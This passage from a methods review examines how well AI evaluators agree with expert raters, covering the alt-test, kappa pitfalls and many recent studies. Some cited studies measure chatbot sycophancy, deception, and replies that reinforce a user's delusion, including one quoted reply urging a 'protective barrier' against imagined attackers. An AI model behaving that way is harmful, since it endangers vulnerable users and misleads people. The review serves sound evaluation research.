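Another remedy is leave-one-out comparison. Researchers hold out one expert, compare both that expert and the AI evaluator with the remaining experts, and repeat this for each panel member. This measures the expert and the AI against the same reference, which includes neither one's ratings.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a statistical test on this idea, the alt-test for short. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

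1. Hold out one expert. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label as the AI evaluator, and the share who gave the same label as the held-out expert. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the remaining experts' ratings instead.
2. Calculate how often the AI evaluator does at least as well as the held-out expert (ρ_AI) and how often the expert does at least as well as the evaluator (ρ_expert). Ties count towards both.
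3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_AI is significantly greater than ρ_expert − ε. The tolerance ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of experts against whom the AI evaluator passes. If ω is at least 0.5, Calderon and colleagues consider it justified to use the evaluator in place of a human annotator.

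In the hypothetical study, the result depends on ε. Most comparisons are ties, either because the evaluator and the held-out expert gave the same label or because the other two experts disagreed with each other. A held-out expert wins only on the four outputs where the experts were unanimous and the evaluator disagreed with them. The evaluator wins against a lone dissenter when it agreed with the other two experts, which happened on 12 outputs. If each expert was the dissenter on four of them, ρ_AI and ρ_expert are both 0.96. The evaluator then beats all three experts with ε = 0.2, so ω is 1, but it beats none of them with ε = 0, which requires it to do strictly better than an expert, so ω is 0.

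A tolerance of 0.2 is generous when ties are this common. If the evaluator contradicted all three experts on 15 of the 80 unanimous outputs instead of 4, it would still pass with ω = 1. It would match the consensus on only 77 percent of outputs, and its κ would be about 0.45 if its errors were split equally between the two directions.

Some evaluators fail the test even with this tolerance. Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain prompts, none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of expert ratings of summaries, even at ε = 0.2. Two passed on SummEval once the prompt included four graded examples. Researchers therefore need to rerun the test whenever they change the model or the prompt.

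### Three lawyers and 50 exam answers

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter setting, ε = 0. The benchmark contains questions from law exams at the University of Zurich, and its AI evaluator takes the lowest of three language models' scores. Three legal experts independently graded 50 answers from 0 to 10. On average, their grades had a correlation of 0.70 and a quadratic-weighted κ of 0.49, and differed by 1.95 points.

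Each of the three experts was held out in turn, and the AI evaluator's scores were closer than that expert's to the mean of the other two on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. All three results remained significant after correction, so ω was 1. This is much stronger evidence than a pass at ε = 0.2, because the evaluator had to be significantly closer than each expert.

The evaluator's win still needs careful interpretation. Differences in strictness lower a quadratic-weighted κ but not a correlation, so the gap between the κ of 0.49 and the correlation of 0.70 suggests that some experts graded more harshly than others or used the scale differently. A held-out expert with unusual grading habits would often give scores far from those of the other two. An evaluator of moderate strictness could then agree with those two more closely than the held-out expert did, without understanding the law any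 better.

The counting of ties may also have helped the evaluator. Its wins and losses add up to 50 against every expert, so any ties, where the evaluator and the expert gave the same score, must have been counted as wins or losses. If they were counted as wins for the evaluator, the win counts overstate its lead. Fan and colleagues also used the alt-test to find suitable models and combinations of models, apparently on the same 50 answers. A fresh sample would be a fairer test of the combination they chose.

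### A perfect winning rate and no verdict

In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested a product made by their employer, Redpine, a company that gives AI systems access to scientific papers. They decided that a perfect win rate was not enough. Claude Sonnet 5 checked biomedical answers against lists of required claims, judging whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not address each claim. Another model, Jev, served as a second evaluator.

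To check both evaluators, three experts with PhDs labelled the answers to 22 randomly chosen questions, with 154 claims to judge. Before the labelling began, Dorm and Vesterbacka set minimum levels of agreement between the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. They required 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way label. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so the researchers did not call either evaluator adequate.

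Both evaluators had a winning rate of 100 percent at ε = 0.2. In a like-for-like comparison, Sonnet 5 had an average κ of 0.59 with single experts and Jev had 0.55, both higher than the 0.48 between two experts. But Dorm and Vesterbacka describe the result as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it".

A rough calculation supports their caution. If two labels are equally common and each expert makes independent errors at the same rate, the κ between a perfect evaluator and a single expert is the square root of the κ between experts. With a κ of 0.48 between experts, even a perfect evaluator would probably score only about 0.69. Any evaluator with fewer errors than the experts would score above 0.48, so beating this low baseline is weak evidence that an evaluator is good enough to use.

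Dorm and Vesterbacka also say that the alt-test gets easier to pass the more a panel disagrees. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, warn that an AI evaluator is less likely to pass when annotators disagree a lot, because it is harder to establish whether the AI or a human annotator is closer to an inconsistent group.

Both can be right. Disagreement among the experts can make the test easier to pass for an evaluator that labels at random. If three experts and the AI evaluator all tossed coins to label 100 outputs as pass or fail, the evaluator and a held-out expert would each win on about 12 outputs and tie on the rest. At ε = 0.2, the evaluator would nearly always pass the test. Against the panel in the hypothetical study, the same evaluator would contradict the experts on about 40 outputs where all three agreed, and it would fail.

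The difficulty that Calderon and colleagues describe can matter more on a fine scale, where ties are rare. An evaluator as good as the experts would win about half of the comparisons and lose the rest. With 50 items, that much variation would usually make it fail even at ε = 0.2. A good evaluator can thus fail because the study is small and noisy, even though a useless one can pass when the grades are pass/fail and the tolerance is generous.

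### What a pass shows

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), designed by the three alt-test researchers and others, ties the tolerance to the experts' own agreement. The test replaces one expert label on each item with the AI evaluator's label, calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the panel before and after, and repeats this on many resampled versions of the data. By default, the evaluator passes if the swap raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by significantly less than 10 percent.

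In the hypothetical study, the experts' disagreement is about 0.32, so the margin is 0.03. Swapping in the evaluator's labels leaves the panel's average agreement unchanged, but with 100 outputs the standard error of the change is about 0.045, which is larger than the margin. The evaluator would therefore probably fail, although it passes the alt-test easily at ε = 0.2. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, Omar and colleagues report passes in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when they used each model's best prompt.

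Omar and colleagues also recommend the test only where the experts' agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the experts may have no common judgement for an evaluator to preserve. Redpine's panel would clear this minimum comfortably, but it fell well short of the levels that Dorm and Vesterbacka required. They wanted enough agreement to treat the experts' labels as a sound reference, whereas Omar and colleagues want enough for the comparison to be meaningful. Dorm and Vesterbacka's standard is more relevant for anyone who plans to rely on the evaluator's verdicts.

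Even with a reliable panel, passing the alt-test shows only that the AI evaluator could replace one expert. Researchers who then drop the whole panel are replacing a majority vote, which is often more accurate than any single member. Calderon and colleagues also prove that an evaluator does best on the alt-test by always giving the majority label. An evaluator that caught a fault all three experts missed would score worse than each of them on that item.

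The alt-test also weighs every win equally. In the hypothetical study, the evaluator contradicted a unanimous panel on four outputs but made up for it by avoiding the lone dissenters' mistakes on others. ω would be the same even if those four outputs were summaries that left out a blood thinner.

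## How closely do AI evaluators agree with experts in recent studies?

In the studies compared here, κ between an AI evaluator and human raters is mostly between 0.55 and 0.85, and usually within about 0.1 of the κ between the human raters themselves. But the studies differ in their questions, answer scales and choice of items, and each of these differences can change κ as much as switching models does.

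*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses AI evaluators for three judgments about formulas that language models propose. One evaluator decides whether a formula written from memory has the same form as the published law. Another checks formulas against a list of scientific requirements, such as never giving a negative output, and uses a five-level scale to grade how much of a hidden law a formula recovers. Five researchers with scientific training labelled the same items without seeing the evaluators' labels or the names of the models that wrote the formulas.

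In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot replies to users who describe delusions or hallucinations. They turned published case descriptions into 16 first-person messages, collected replies from four chatbots, and had three language models check each reply against seven yes-or-no criteria. Two people also checked every reply against these criteria, making 448 judgments each, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

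Google Research compared its own AI grader with human experts in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026). Participants spent 30 minutes on a group task with AI teammates, which might start a conflict to test how the participant handled it. Two education specialists from New York University scored the conversations from 1 to 4 on conflict resolution and project management, or noted when a conversation contained too little evidence. The study also compared an AI grader with trained experts on high-school students' creative work.

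*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes survey papers, which review the research on a topic. Experts and an AI evaluator each chose the better of two surveys or declared a tie.

The last two rows of the table repeat results from the previous section for comparison. The words in brackets show whether κ compares the AI evaluator with a combined label or with individual raters.

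| Study | Task | Human raters | Items | AI evaluator | κ, AI with humans | κ between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Does the formula match the published law? | 5 experts | 135 | GPT-4.1 | 0.77 (majority) | 0.76 |
| Same | Does it meet the scientific requirements? | 5 experts | 892 checks on 135 formulas | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.82 (majority) | 0.87 |
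| Same | How much of the hidden law does it recover? | 5 experts | 135 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84, quadratic weights (majority) | 0.84, quadratic weights |
| Reese and colleagues | Is the reply safe for a user with psychosis? | 2 people without clinical training | 448 checks on 64 replies | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 (consensus) | 0.80 |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | Majority of three models | 0.74 (consensus) | 0.80 |
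| Yang and colleagues | Which survey paper is better? | Domain experts | Pairs of surveys | Language-model judge | 0.65 (individuals) | 0.70 |
| Globerson and colleagues | Conflict resolution and project management | 2 education specialists | About 90 conversations rated by both | Gemini 3.0 with a fitted model | "Similar" to the experts | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Same | Creativity, each item scored 0 to 2 | Trained experts | 180 submissions | Gemini | 0.66 | – |
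| Dorm and Vesterbacka | Does the answer state the required claim? | 3 experts with PhDs | 154 claims | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 (individuals) | 0.48 |
| Han and colleagues | Is the answer right, partly right or wrong? | 3 trained annotators | 1,994 answers | Best four of 54 models | 0.80 to 0.81 (individuals) | 0.80 |

### How near the experts' own agreement?

The researchers note that the AI evaluator's κ lies within the range of κ values for pairs of experts on all three scientific-law tasks. This is a lenient standard because the range extends down to the κ of the two experts who agreed least, and because comparing the evaluator with a majority vote tends to raise its κ.

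A sixth expert would have had the same advantage. That expert's κ with the majority would probably lie between the experts' κ with one another and its square root, depending on why the experts disagree. The range is 0.76 to 0.87 for matching the published law and 0.87 to 0.93 for the scientific requirements. The evaluator's κ for matching the published law was 0.77 (95 percent interval ±0.11), just inside the range. Its κ for the scientific requirements was 0.82 (±0.05), which is below the range, though the top of the interval just reaches it. On the scientific requirements, the evaluator was therefore probably a little less reliable than another expert would have been.

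The study also gives a fairer comparison, using agreement between individual experts as the benchmark. The evaluators' κ with single experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across the three tasks, while κ between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91. Any shortfall in the evaluators' agreement relative to the experts' must therefore be modest.

By the same reasoning, a third rater in the psychosis study who was as good as the first two would probably have a κ of 0.80 to 0.89 with their consensus, so Gemini's 0.75 is somewhat low. Reese and colleagues ran each model with 25 random seeds and averaged the results, which reduces the random variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the small number of messages.

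Yang and colleagues average κ over pairs made up of one expert and the AI evaluator and over pairs of experts, so the two figures are directly comparable. They also replaced one expert in the panel with the evaluator, which changed Fleiss's kappa from 0.66 to 0.64. Using a random labeller instead reduced it to 0.25. The evaluator's judgments of surveys clearly have much in common with the experts', but a random labeller is a very weak baseline. The win rates in the study's human evaluation rest on 24 expert judgments each. If the kappas come from a sample of similar size, a difference of 0.05 between experts and evaluator is too small to interpret in either direction.

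The "similar" result in the Google study came from an evaluator calibrated to the two expert raters. Gemini rated each of the participant's turns 20 times, and a regression model fitted to the experts' ratings converted the turn ratings into a score for the whole conversation. The researchers tested each conversation on a model fitted to the others, so the score being predicted was not used in the fitting. The model still reflected how strict these two raters were and how they weighed individual turns. An evaluator using only the rubric would lack this information and might agree less well with new raters.

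The baseline is also imprecise. About half of the 373 conversations received an expert rating, and about half of those received two. With only about 90 conversations rated twice, the 95 percent interval around a κ of 0.5 is roughly ±0.18, so quite different levels of agreement could produce similar estimates.

### The criterion

In the psychosis study, agreement varied more across the seven criteria than across the three models. Overall κ was 0.56 for Kimi K2, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.75 for Gemini. The κ of their majority vote ranged from 0.34 for whether the reply encourages or expands on the user's delusion to 0.97 for whether it fails to suggest professional help.

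A reader can usually settle the first question by looking for a recommendation to see a doctor or therapist. The second requires deciding where sympathy ends and encouragement begins. Some replies are plainly encouragement. When a user claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack by green shadows, Llama suggested building a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", depending on the nature of the powers. A reply that only asks how the shadows make the user feel is much harder to classify.

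The κ for each criterion is estimated from 64 replies. If the two labels were about equally common, a κ of 0.97 would mean one disagreement in 64, and the confidence interval around 0.34 would be about ±0.23. The true uncertainty is greater because the 64 replies answer only 16 messages. Even so, the gap between the two criteria is too large for sampling error to explain.

Averages over criteria can therefore hide the criterion on which an evaluator is weakest. Pooling criteria can also inflate κ. Suppose half of a study's checks concern a fault present in 90 percent of outputs, and the other half concern a fault present in 10 percent. Two raters who label at random, saying "yes" at these rates, would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the checks. Within each criterion, this equals chance agreement, so κ is 0. If the researchers pool all the checks, both raters say "yes" half the time,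 so chance agreement drops to 50 percent and κ becomes 0.32/0.50 = 0.64.

The raters in this example agree only that one fault is common and the other rare. Real studies are less extreme, but this kind of agreement could have raised the pooled figures for the psychosis criteria and the 892 scientific checks. It would also raise the κ between humans, so it would distort the comparison within each study less than it would distort the absolute values.

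Many of the scientific checks have a definite answer that someone can calculate. For instance, the AI evaluator could run the formula on test values to see whether the output rises when it should. These definite answers probably help explain why the experts' κ was as high as 0.87. Globerson and colleagues found a κ of only 0.45 to 0.64 between specialists judging whether and how well someone handled a conflict, even after several rounds of calibration.

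Researchers also change criteria in response to low agreement. Reese and colleagues redefined the criteria on which raters disagreed, using three messages they excluded from the main test. The Google team revised its rubrics where experts disagreed or found them ambiguous. Clearer wording is an improvement, but it can also replace a difficult professional question with a related, easier one. Researchers cannot tell from a higher κ which of these happened.

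### The grading scale

In the hypothetical study, a panel and an AI evaluator grade 100 outputs as fail, minor flaws or sound. The rows below all use the same grades and show how much the scale alone can change κ.

| Treatment of the same grades | Exact agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Three grades, unweighted | 78% | 0.67 |
| Fail against the other two grades | 88% | 0.71 |
| Three grades, linear weights | 78% | 0.73 |
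| Sound against the other two grades | 88% | 0.75 |
| Three grades, quadratic weights | 78% | 0.80 |

Merging grades removes disagreements between them but also raises chance agreement, so κ may not change much. Here κ depends on where the researchers draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable, even though raw agreement is 88 percent with either cutoff.

Quadratic weights have a larger effect on the scientific-law results. The five-level score has the highest κ in that study, 0.84, even though exact agreement was only 66.7 percent, compared with 89 and 92 percent on the two yes-or-no tasks. The researchers merged the rarely used bottom level with the next and spread the sample about evenly over the resulting four strata. If both sides used four levels equally often, chance agreement would be 25 percent and the unweighted κ only about 0.56.

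The weighted figure is reasonable for this purpose because nearly all mismatches were one level apart, which is acceptable when scores are averaged over many formulas. It is less reassuring when a single level matters. On this scale, 0.75 means that a formula contains most of the hidden law's added terms, and 1 means that it has the complete structure. A reader who wants to know whether a model fully recovered the law needs a separate figure for agreement on that distinction.

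Finer scales still require a cut-off. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measure harmful changes in language models after additional training. Their AI evaluators score responses from 0 to 100 on eight kinds of behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a score below 30 counts as misaligned. A response that scores 31 therefore gets the same label as one that scores 100, but a different label from one that scores 29. Two raters could give similar scores and still have a low κ once those scores are converted to labels.

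The same paper cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when researchers re-score identical responses with another evaluator or threshold. It therefore checks whether the models stay in the same order across five misalignment thresholds and three coherence thresholds. It also uses two evaluators, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and calculates the change in behavior separately for each before averaging, to avoid assuming that a score of 40 means the same thing from both.

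Reese and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions partly because an earlier study of mental-health chatbots found very little agreement between AI evaluators and people. That study used a ten-point scale and broad criteria not specific to one condition. Reese and colleagues changed the scale, the criteria and the condition together, so their better results don't establish how much the simpler scale contributed.

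Adding up scores can make agreement look better still. In the creativity test, κ was 0.66 on individual items scored from 0 to 2, while the evaluator's and the experts' total scores had a correlation of 0.88. The difference arises partly because a correlation ignores any constant difference in strictness, and partly because items scored too high offset others scored too low. Globerson and colleagues argue that the total matters more because it describes a student's ability. That is fair for a final grade, but the item-level κ of 0.66 is more relevant when a teacher uses the item scores to tell a student what to improve.

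### Which items count

For each task in the scientific-law benchmark, the researchers drew 15 items from each of nine models and spread them evenly across the evaluator's verdicts, which tests each kind of verdict properly. The researchers say the results describe agreement on this validation sample, not average agreement over the benchmark's raw output, and the two can differ substantially.

In the hypothetical study, κ dropped from 0.71 to 0.43 when only 5 percent of outputs were faulty. The same drop occurs when the evaluator gives a fail to 5 percent of the sample instead of half, even if the panel confirms its passes and fails at the same rates as before. A balanced sample can therefore give a much higher κ than routine output would.

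Weighted κ has a similar weakness, because its chance term depends on how widely the scores are spread. If the four levels were equally common and the mismatches were like those in the scientific-law sample, quadratic κ would be about 0.85, close to the published value. If 60 percent of scores were on one level and 20 percent on each neighboring level, mismatches of the same size would give about 0.53. The evaluator's κ would therefore be lower for models that produce mostly middling formulas, even though its typical error would be no larger.

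Researchers can also remove difficult items after grading. The Google study calculates agreement on the 1-to-4 scores only for conversations that both raters considered scorable. This excludes a conversation if one rater saw a clear attempt to resolve a conflict and the other saw nothing relevant. Such disagreements count in a separate κ for whether there was enough evidence, so readers need both figures.

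Refusals raise the same problem in Domingues and colleagues' benchmark. A refusal is the desired response to a harmful request and stays in the calculation. The researchers exclude refusals for behaviors such as hallucination, where the evaluator compares an answer with a known fact, because a refusal contains no answer to compare. Any κ values for the two groups of behaviors would therefore come from differently selected responses. If refusals are easy to recognise, keeping them in would also tend to raise raw agreement.

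### Who the raters were

The "experts" in these studies vary widely in expertise. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that their raters, who judged replies to users with psychosis, had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training or professional experience with such patients. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, so the study tests whether a model applies clinically informed rules as two careful lay readers do. It does not test whether the model would agree with a psychiatrist about which replies are dangerous.

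This could matter most for the criterion with the lowest agreement. A clinician might recognise a subtle way of reinforcing a delusion that both the lay raters and the AI evaluator missed, and then a κ based on the lay raters' labels would be too high. But clinicians might disagree among themselves more than the lay raters did, because each would bring different experience to a rule that the lay raters could only apply as written.

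Yang and colleagues recruited students and researchers with relevant academic experience, and the scientific-law study used researchers with training in scientific domains. These people are suitable readers for survey papers and formulas, but they were not necessarily specialists in every topic. The scientific-law benchmark spans six disciplines, and all five experts labelled every item. On problems outside their own field, they presumably relied more on the reference formula and the checklist. The AI evaluator had both as well, and relying on the same written material tends to raise agreement.

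### What can be compared

The κ values in the table don't give a reliable ranking of the evaluators because they measure agreement in different ways. GPT-5.4-mini's 0.84 uses quadratic weights, a majority of five and a balanced sample. The 0.65 for survey papers is an average over individual experts choosing between two papers, with ties allowed. The difference of 0.19 is therefore almost no evidence of which model is the better evaluator or which task is easier.

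Scores are easier to compare when two models grade the same items against the same labels. In the psychosis study, Gemini's lead over Kimi (0.75 to 0.56) is probably real, but its lead of 0.01 over the three-model majority is too small to interpret. The majority vote may have added little because the other two models were weaker and could outvote Gemini when both were wrong.

Comparing the AI evaluator's κ with the experts' κ is also sound within a single study if both are measured on the same basis, as with Yang and colleagues' two figures or those for Redpine's biomedical answers. Across studies, comparing the gap between the two kappas is safer than comparing the kappas themselves, but it is still a rough comparison because small panels and inconsistent experts make a small gap easier to achieve.

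Two AI evaluators can rank chatbots in the same order and still disagree about individual replies. *EUDAIMONIA*, which tests chatbots for behavior such as flattery and encouraging emotional dependence, used Claude Opus 4.6 as its main evaluator. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed the order of the 26 tested models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. This is good evidence that the leaderboard does not depend on one company's evaluator. But if one evaluator flagged an extra tenth of every chatbot's replies, it would produce the same order as the other while disagreeing with it on at least 10 percent of replies. Anyone using the verdicts to block individual replies would still need to know how often the evaluators agree reply by reply.

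## How much of the remaining disagreement falls on items that divide the experts?

In the hypothetical study, the AI evaluator disagrees with the panel consensus on 12 outputs. Eight of these are among the 20 outputs that split the experts, so a fifth of the outputs accounts for two thirds of the residual disagreement. The tables below separate these 20 outputs from the rest, again assuming that half of the split votes had a majority for "fail".

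| 80 unanimous outputs | Panel: fail | Panel: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator: fail | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| AI evaluator: pass | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 80 |

| 20 split outputs | Panel: fail | Panel: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator: fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| AI evaluator: pass | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

On the unanimous outputs, observed agreement is 95 percent and chance agreement is 62.5 percent, so κ = 0.325/0.375 = 0.87. On the split outputs, observed agreement is 60 percent and chance agreement is 50 percent, so κ = 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. The overall κ of 0.71 describes neither group well. With only 20 split outputs, though, the 95 percent confidence interval for their κ runs from about −0.23 to 0.63.

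Agreement should drop somewhat on split outputs, because a 2 to 1 majority is wrong more often than a unanimous panel. But the drop would be small if the experts and the AI evaluator all erred independently and were equally likely to err on every output. At the 92.8 percent accuracy that would produce this panel's level of agreement, the evaluator would match the panel on about 93 percent of unanimous outputs and 87 percent of split ones. A fall to 60 percent suggests that some outputs are harder than others for both the experts and the evaluator to label consistently.

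### Fourteen political science studies

The most detailed evidence on real items comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 14 published studies that classify political texts, chose one yes-or-no question from each (such as whether a text contains negative campaigning), and drew 100 random texts per study. The three authors, all doctoral students trained in political science, labelled every text independently, without practising or discussing difficult cases. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, labelled the same texts using the same codebooks, which are written coding rules much like rubrics. The task closely resembles pass/fail grading, although the texts are not AI outputs.

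Agreement among the coders varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where pairs of coders gave the same label only 53 percent of the time. Nakamura and colleagues therefore divided the studies into two groups of seven, with alpha above or below 0.4. The coders' average alpha was 0.61 in the higher-agreement group and 0.28 in the lower-agreement group. Excluding Mistral 7B, the models' alpha with the coders ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 in the higher-agreement group and from 0.29 to 0.44 in the lower-agreement group.

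Part of that parallel is mathematically unavoidable, because no model can agree with all the coders when they contradict one another. To see whether the disagreements fell on the same texts, the researchers set one coder aside and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they did not. They then compared each model with the third coder, and repeated this with each coder set aside in turn. The models matched the third coder on 89 percent of clear texts and 66 percent of ambiguous ones in the higher-agreement studies, and on 81 and 65 percent in the lower-agreement studies.

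These categories differ slightly from a division by panel vote, because the "clear" comparisons also include the split texts where the coder set aside was the lone dissenter. With two possible labels, when the other two coders disagree, the coder set aside must agree with one of them and so is in the majority. The figures of 66 and 65 percent are therefore the models' agreement with the majority vote on split texts.

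The published agreement between coders implies that they disagreed on 395 of the 1,400 texts. Excluding these from the "clear" comparisons gives an estimate of how often the models agreed with a unanimous panel, and therefore of how much of the models' disagreement was on texts that divided the coders.

| | Split items | AI agreement, unanimous items | AI agreement, split items | Share of AI disagreements on split items |
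|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical study | 20% | 95% | 60% | 67% |
| Higher-agreement studies | 19% | about 93% | 66% | about 55% |
| Lower-agreement studies | 37% | about 90% | 65% | about 68% |

The estimates are rough because they start from averages over studies and over models of very different ability. They suggest that somewhat more than half of the disagreements were on texts that divided the coders, and that in the rest, a third to nearly half, the models contradicted all three coders.

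The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that split the coders. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. In the higher-agreement studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. In the lower-agreement studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Both differences are statistically significant.

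Impurity is 0.14 when one of 13 models disagrees with the rest, and 0.26 when two do. So even on texts that split the coders, the models mostly agreed with one another. Disagreement among models is a useful warning that a text may divide people, but people may also disagree about texts on which the models agree.

Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models and the coders. The researchers recruited 165 people online and gave each of them 20 texts from one study, ten on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. Impurity among the crowd workers was 0.14 higher on the texts where the models agreed least. It was also 0.10 higher on texts that split the coders than on texts where the coders were unanimous. However, the crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did.

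The number of split texts may be unusually high. Nakamura and colleagues wrote the codebooks from descriptions in the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5, and these may be vaguer than the original coders' instructions. A check on three studies with their original, more detailed codebooks supported the main findings. The researchers also acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more than they did, so their results don't show that the models match trained experts.

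### What a clearer codebook changed

For one of the 14 tasks, deciding whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the same coders and models relabelled the same texts, the coders' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, perhaps because they could not apply the longer instructions consistently.

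The coders' improvement is hard to attribute to the wording alone. They had already labelled these texts once and had also developed the new rules, so they may have come to share an interpretation that the codebook does not fully spell out. The models had no such advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the wording mattered. But part of the models' improvement could come from the coders labelling more consistently, because consistent labels are easier to match even if a model's own labels stay the same. A rise in agreement among the models would be clearer evidence.

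### Studies with other panels

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) used larger panels. In its benchmark, UPHELD, a language model writes the next turn in conversations written by professional script writers. Five annotators then rate how similar the model's turn is to the writer's in content and style, and whether it is reasonable. The average κ between annotators was 0.33, and all five agreed on about 25 percent of items. The table shows how often two kinds of AI evaluator agreed with the annotators' most common score.

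| Annotators who gave the most common score | AI evaluator, 1-to-5 scale | AI evaluator, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 34% | 75.5% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 38% | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 63% | 93% |

The trend is clear, but the items in the top category may be too easy. The annotators agreed most on two kinds of control item, random replies and paraphrases of the writer's own reply. Almost anyone can see that a random reply is very different from the original and that a paraphrase is nearly the same. If the table includes these items, they probably explain part of the jump in the last row. The first row is hard to interpret for the yes-or-no evaluator. Five yes-or-no votes always give a majority of at least three, so the human scores in that row must come from a graded question that the researchers somehow matched to yes-or-no verdicts.

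The graded evaluator still gave a different score on 37 percent of the items where all five people agreed. Human disagreement cannot explain those mismatches, although some may be differences of only one step on the scale.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the judge follows the text of a law or its purpose. For every question they chose between two opposing positions or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Fleiss's kappa among the annotators was 0.47. Ten language models answered the same questions, and the five questions on which the annotators agreed most with each other were also the five on which the models agreed most with the annotators.

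Every model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators had split 2 to 1 than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three had given different answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models are uncertain where people are. Counting these answers measures uncertainty more directly than inferring it from conflicting labels, but part of the increase may come from how the votes are grouped. If three annotators choose three different answers, one must have chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say". A model that just used that option about as often as the annotators did could show a similar increase.

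### Similar kappas, different items

Some studies wrongly infer from similar kappas that people and AI evaluators struggle with the same items. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows why this doesn't follow. It examines what chatbots do when a user disputes an answer. An AI evaluator, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each reply in four ways, including whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. One expert labelled 320 replies, and a second labelled 100 of those.

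On the label for what happened to the claim, κ was 0.52 between the AI evaluator and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Alnasser and colleagues take this to suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the distinction itself rather than the AI evaluator. However, when both experts agreed, the evaluator matched them only 44.9 percent of the time on this label, compared with at least 84 percent on the other three.

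The two experts gave the same label to 69 of the 100 replies. The AI evaluator matched them on 31 of those and contradicted both on 38. Even if it also disagreed with the first expert on all 31 replies on which the experts differed, 55 percent of its disagreements with that expert would be on replies on which the experts agreed.

When the researchers merged the four outcomes into two, keeping or dropping the claim, the match rose to 85.2 percent. The AI evaluator therefore seems to distinguish "maintained" from "modified" differently from both experts. Better instructions might correct this consistent difference in how it applies the rubric.

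The AI evaluator agreed with the first expert on 70.9 percent of all 320 replies, but on at most 62 of the 100 replies in this subset. It matched 31 of the 69 labels the experts shared, and could have matched the first expert on at most all 31 of the others. Either this subset was much harder for the evaluator than the rest, or one of the published figures is wrong.

Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, rely on a similar comparison with less data. They test whether chatbots abandon their positions when a user raises philosophical arguments, for example that no claim can ever be certain. GPT-4o scores whether the chatbot held its position, partly gave it up or fully gave it up in each reply. On 30 replies, κ for whether the chatbot gave up any of its position was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between GPT-4o and people.

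Au and Noronha conclude that unclear labels near the "partly given up" boundary cause most of the errors. But with 30 replies, the 95 percent interval around 0.395 runs from about 0.06 to 0.73. The larger sample of 152 gives better support, because only 2.6 percent of the evaluator's scores were two steps away from the human score, so most disagreements were between neighboring labels. The same replies did not necessarily divide the people, since an evaluator that is always slightly too strict would also differ mostly by one step.

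### Ambiguous or merely hard

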